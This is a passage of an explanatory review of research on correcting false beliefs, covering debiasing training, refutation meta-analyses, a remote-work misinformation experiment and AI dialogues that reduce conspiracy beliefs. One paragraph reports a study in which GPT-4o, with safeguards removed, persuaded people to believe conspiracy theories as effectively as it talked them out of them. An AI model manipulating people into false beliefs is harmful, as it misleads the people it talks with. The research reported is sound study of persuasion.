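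The content of the reasons can't easily explain this reversal, because arguing at length for a false belief weakened it and arguing at length against it strengthened it. In the firefighter experiments, by contrast, writing an explanation for the false belief helped it survive. The results probably differ because one good story about a brave or careful firefighter comes easily, while a long list of separate reasons does not.

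Anyone using these methods should therefore ask for a few reasons and stop before people run out. That point varies by topic, since people may struggle to find two reasons on one question but easily find ten on another. Even the three counter-arguments that Siebert and Siebert asked for may have been too many for some participants, and the difficulty of finding them could have reduced the benefit.

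### Whether the habit lasts

In all of these experiments, someone prompted people to think of alternatives. Outside a laboratory, people would have to remember to do it themselves, and there is very little evidence that they can learn to. The most direct recent test is *"Consider-the-Opposite" Debiasing to Improve Self-Assessment Accuracy in Anesthesiology Trainees* (2025), in which trainees rated their own skills before and after a consider-the-opposite exercise. Their accuracy rose by 1 percent for technical skills and by 5.6 percent for communication and leadership. Both gains were below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

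Broader training in avoiding bias has a mixed record. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases among students* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Teaching reduced some biases but barely reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes.

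Heerma van Voss and colleagues had better results with confirmation bias. They gave 56 national risk analysts and 116 master's students about 40 minutes of training, with a lecture and a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups remained clearly biased after the training, but less so than before, on general problems as well as on problems about risks such as floods and terrorism. However, the participants took the second test straight after the training, and there was no untrained group to show how much of the improvement came from practice.

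Much longer training has had more lasting effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 undergraduates, some in a semester-long class that taught five rules of reasoning and the rest in other philosophy classes. The class reduced four biases, such as letting money already spent influence a decision, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement was still there 16 months later. Students started with easy cases, in which they readily agreed to a rule, and spent the rest of the semester practicing spotting where the same rule applied in cases that looked quite different.

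Considering the opposite was not one of the five rules, but it is about as simple as they are, so the same kind of teaching might work for it. Recognizing when to use it would probably be harder than learning it. A student can learn to notice money already spent, but someone who is judging evidence unfairly usually has no sign that anything is wrong.

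## Detailed refutation: supplying the reasons a claim is false

A detailed refutation gives people the arguments against a claim, which counter-explanation and considering the opposite leave them to find themselves. Most fact-checks take this form, so researchers have studied it far more than the other remedies, though much of that research deals with beliefs people already held rather than beliefs an experimenter created.

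### What a refutation adds to a retraction

A retraction states only that earlier information was false, while a refutation also explains why it was false or what is true instead. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections of common myths, including the belief that alcohol helps people sleep. A retraction would only call this a myth, but the paper's refutation added that drinking before bed disrupts REM sleep and then causes shallow sleep and repeated waking. So although alcohol may help people fall asleep, they sleep worse.

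The point about falling asleep matters because it explains why the myth seemed true. Someone who has dozed off easily after two glasses of wine has a reason to doubt a bare retraction. The refutation lets them give up the conclusion without rejecting the memory. Refuting the arson report in the fire story similarly fills a gap by giving readers another cause for the fire. Siebert and Siebert repeat the usual advice to offer an alternative that explains as much as the false claim did and is about as complex.

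Another theory of why refutations work is that people can't erase a mistake from memory, so the correct account has to compete with it. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) reviews this theory as an explanation for refutation texts, which state a common mistake, say that it is wrong and then give the correct account. On this theory, reading the mistake and the correct account close together brings both to mind at once, which gives the correct account a chance to prevail.

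Danielson and colleagues combined 294 effect sizes from 76 studies and found that refutation texts corrected scientific misconceptions better than other texts did. None of the 26 other factors they examined changed this advantage. Because an ordinary informational text can explain a topic just as fully without mentioning the misconception, the comparison is better evidence for naming the misconception than for adding detail.

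### Whether more detail helps

Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) examined the role of detail in refutations in *Debunking*, a meta-analysis that combined results from 52 samples with 6,878 participants in total. The experiments dealt with false news reports, such as one about a warehouse fire, and false political claims, such as the "death panels" supposedly created by the 2010 US health care law.

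Chan and colleagues compared people who received a correction with two other groups. The difference from people who received only the false information, called the debunking effect, had a Cohen's d between 1.14 and 1.33. The difference from people who were never misled, called the persistence effect, had a d between 0.75 and 1.06. Both effects are large, so the corrections changed beliefs a great deal but left much of the false information's influence in place.

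Persistence was stronger, and debunking weaker, when people had thought of reasons for the false claim. This fits the firefighter experiments, in which students who explained the invented evidence kept more of the belief. Corrections also worked better when people thought of reasons against the false claim, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on the meta-analysis, *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct 'fake news'* (2017). That seems to favor counter-explanation, but in Siebert and Siebert's randomized first experiment, reading arguments worked better than writing them.

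The results for detail were stranger. More detailed corrections went with more debunking but also with more persistence. This could happen even if detail only helps, because the studies differed in many other ways. Suppose one research team corrects a weak claim in a single sentence, while another uses a full page to correct a very convincing one:

| | Effect of the false claim | Removed by the correction | Left over |
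|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim, short correction | 1.0 | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 |
| Convincing claim, detailed correction | 2.4 | 1.4 (58%) | 1.0 |

In this invented example, the detailed correction is associated with more debunking and more persistence, although it removed a larger share of the false belief. The extra persistence comes from the claim. Detail could also cause some persistence itself, for example by making people think about the false claim for longer. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a correlation across studies. They have to randomly assign people to short or detailed corrections of the same claim.

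*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested detailed refutation with 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. It reports little evidence that a detailed explanation made people more likely to reply to the correction or accept it than a simple one did. However, the study tested how people respond to being corrected, which may differ from what they believe later.

In the press release, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, says that calling something false or explaining it briefly is "largely ineffective." The correlation doesn't support a claim that strong. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reaches the more moderate conclusion that debunking reduces false beliefs without eliminating them and works best with a detailed reason.

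### A misleading average

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had both worked on *Debunking*, published a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation about science. They concluded that the corrections were unsuccessful on average. The average effect was 0.19 as published and 0.11 after they corrected coding errors, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, objected to how the average effect was calculated. It combined effects measuring how far a correction had changed people's beliefs, counted as positive, with effects measuring how much of the false belief was left, counted as negative. Simmons compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the diet worked.

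When Simmons separated the two kinds of effect, the average was 0.48 for the corrections' effect and −0.39 for the influence the false claims still had afterward. Simmons warned readers not to cite these averages either, because the studies in each are too different to combine and some of the effect sizes may be invalid. The averages help show what went wrong with the overall average, but they are poor estimates of how well a correction works.

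Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their method in a reply, explaining that they had wanted to know whether corrections outweigh the misinformation that persists. Only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects, they wrote, so combining the two effects let them use far more of the evidence. They added that they had never suggested corrections had no effect, and put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39.

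The dispute is partly about what counts as success. On Chan and Albarracín's scale, zero means that correction and persistence are equally large. A single experiment scores zero when a correction removes exactly half of the false claim's influence, and few readers would guess that "not successful" could describe such a result. Butler and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of the papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín went through the same 52 papers and counted only six that did.

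Chan and Albarracín make a stronger point about publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished. Studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing, as do studies in which little misinformation persisted. They argue that the combined results look more balanced and are therefore more trustworthy, but two sets of exaggerated results can balance each other without either being accurate. The missing studies are a better reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high.

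Even so, 0.39 is much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 in the earlier meta-analysis. One likely reason is that people often have beliefs about science before an experiment begins, but have none about an invented warehouse fire.

### Refuting a claim about remote work

Siebert and Siebert's firefighter experiment also used a topic on which few people had opinions. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) instead used a question most participants had already thought about, whether companies do better when employees work remotely. The 876 participants, recruited in the UK and aged 18 to 35, read an invented blog article about a study favoring remote work and then learned that it was false.

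On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores favor remote work, the average rose from 4.08 to 4.82 after the article and fell to 4.62 after the retraction. The article had a smaller effect than the invented firefighter evidence, and 42 percent of people showed perseverance, compared with 68.5 percent in the earlier experiment. People counted as showing perseverance if they were at least half a point above their own starting score both before and after the retraction.

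Siebert and Siebert tested two kinds of counter-speech, each with three arguments based on real surveys and research. One kind argued that office work makes companies more productive, while the other argued only that remote work does not increase productivity. The second kind is useful when a fact-checker can show that a claim is unfounded but has no good evidence for the opposite.

Other participants received awareness training, either alone or followed by the arguments for office work. The table covers the 364 people who showed perseverance. The last column is calculated from the averages.

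| Group | Start | After retraction | After treatment | Share of surviving shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.65 | 5.08 | 5.07 | 1% |
| Awareness training | 3.51 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 39% |
| Arguments for office work | 3.50 | 4.99 | 4.05 | 63% |
| Arguments against the remote-work claim | 3.57 | 5.04 | 4.01 | 70% |
| Awareness training and arguments for office work | 3.69 | 4.98 | 3.80 | 91% |

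The two kinds of argument did about equally well, differing by only 0.11 in Cohen's d, but with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Compared with the control group, d was 0.63 for awareness training, 1.02 for the two counter-speech groups together and 1.45 for the combination.

Only the combination of counter-speech and a warning about perseverance brought people back to a level that did not differ significantly from where they had started. It was more effective than counter-speech alone, which suggests that the warning helps even when people also have the arguments. But the combined group also read about a full page of text, twice as much as the others. A full page of arguments alone might have worked as well, but no group received one.

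Counter-speech alone brought people only part of the way back to their baseline, whereas in the firefighter experiment it brought them all the way. Prior opinions may explain the difference. The 364 people selected for showing perseverance began at about 3.6, while the whole sample averaged 4.08, so the selection may have made the baseline look too low, as in the firefighter experiment. The combination may therefore have taken people past their real baseline. Again, no group read the arguments without first seeing the false article.

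### Refutations written by AI

A standard text can't answer every reader's own reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write separate refutations for each person. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, and the model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

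Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average. Most of that belief remained, but many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect because they thought conspiracy theories met psychological needs.

*Just the Facts* (2026) describes two experiments that tested which differences between the AI conversations and an ordinary fact-check mattered. The method still worked when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its responses, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person. People's beliefs weakened more when the AI relied on facts than when it used stories, rapport or appeals to empathy, although this finding is correlational.

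Halving the length of the responses did not remove the effect, so length seems to matter less than whether the evidence answers the person's own reasons. The source may matter little too. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

The same ability can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. A successful refutation therefore doesn't prove that its arguments are true, and people who find a tailored case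 convincing may be no better protected against a false one.

### How long the effect lasts

Neither of Siebert and Siebert's experiments followed people beyond a single session, so the fourth experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues gives a better idea of how long the effects of brief refutations last. The 197 students in it read corrections, each about 65 words long, of myths about topics such as alcohol, hypnotism and the flu. Each student saw corrections on four topics and none on a fifth, which served as a comparison. About half the students rated their beliefs one week later, and the rest after three weeks.

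Belief in the myths was higher at three weeks than at one week, so the corrections had partly worn off. But it was still clearly lower than belief in the myths the students had not seen corrected. The corrections also affected how students applied what they had read, for example when they were asked whether they would advise a friend with insomnia against drinking wine before bed. On these questions, the difference between one week and three weeks was not statistically significant.

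The effect of the AI conversations in the 2024 study lasted longer. It "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months," according to a passage quoted by Nieman Lab. Belief did not return to its uncorrected level during the follow-up in either study. The two results are hard to compare because the conversations were personal and took several minutes, while the students read many short texts on subjects they may not have cared about.

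A lasting correction of one belief doesn't necessarily protect people against the next. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports experiments carried out soon after major events. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 789 Americans with conspiratorial views about it took part. A conversation with an AI reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with an unrelated conversation or a fact sheet.

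Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had received the AI's arguments were less inclined to think that the truth about that attempt would stay hidden. But *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that in a later experiment, after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, the conversations did not reduce conspiratorial beliefs about a mass shooting that followed. A month afterward, belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

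People don't seem to learn to spot falsehoods from these conversations, either. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed their judgments with an AI. The discussions reduced false beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell real news from fake. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small improvement.

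### How often corrections backfire

A correction backfires if it makes people believe the false claim more. Researchers once thought this was a serious risk, particularly when a correction challenged someone's political views. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists many later studies that failed to find the effect, several of them co-written by the researchers who first reported it. In one of the largest, Wood and Porter tested corrections of 52 claims on 10,100 people and found no backfire for any claim.

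Another worry was that repeating a myth to correct it would make it more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. Much of this worry came from an experiment on vaccine information by Skurnik and colleagues. Half an hour after reading a list of myths and facts, people had less favorable attitudes to vaccination than people who had not read it. The experiment is widely cited but was never published, and later research has not consistently reproduced the effect.

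Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments also suggest that fact-checkers can safely mention a myth. Corrections that repeated the myth worked about as well as corrections that stated only the facts, even after three weeks. After a delay, corrections worked slightly better if they stated the myth before the explanation than if they put it at the end.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues did find a different side effect. Students who read only corrections of myths about a topic later doubted true statements about that topic more than students who had read nothing did. The researchers suspect that this may be an artifact of the experiment, because every claim the students had read about the topic was a myth.
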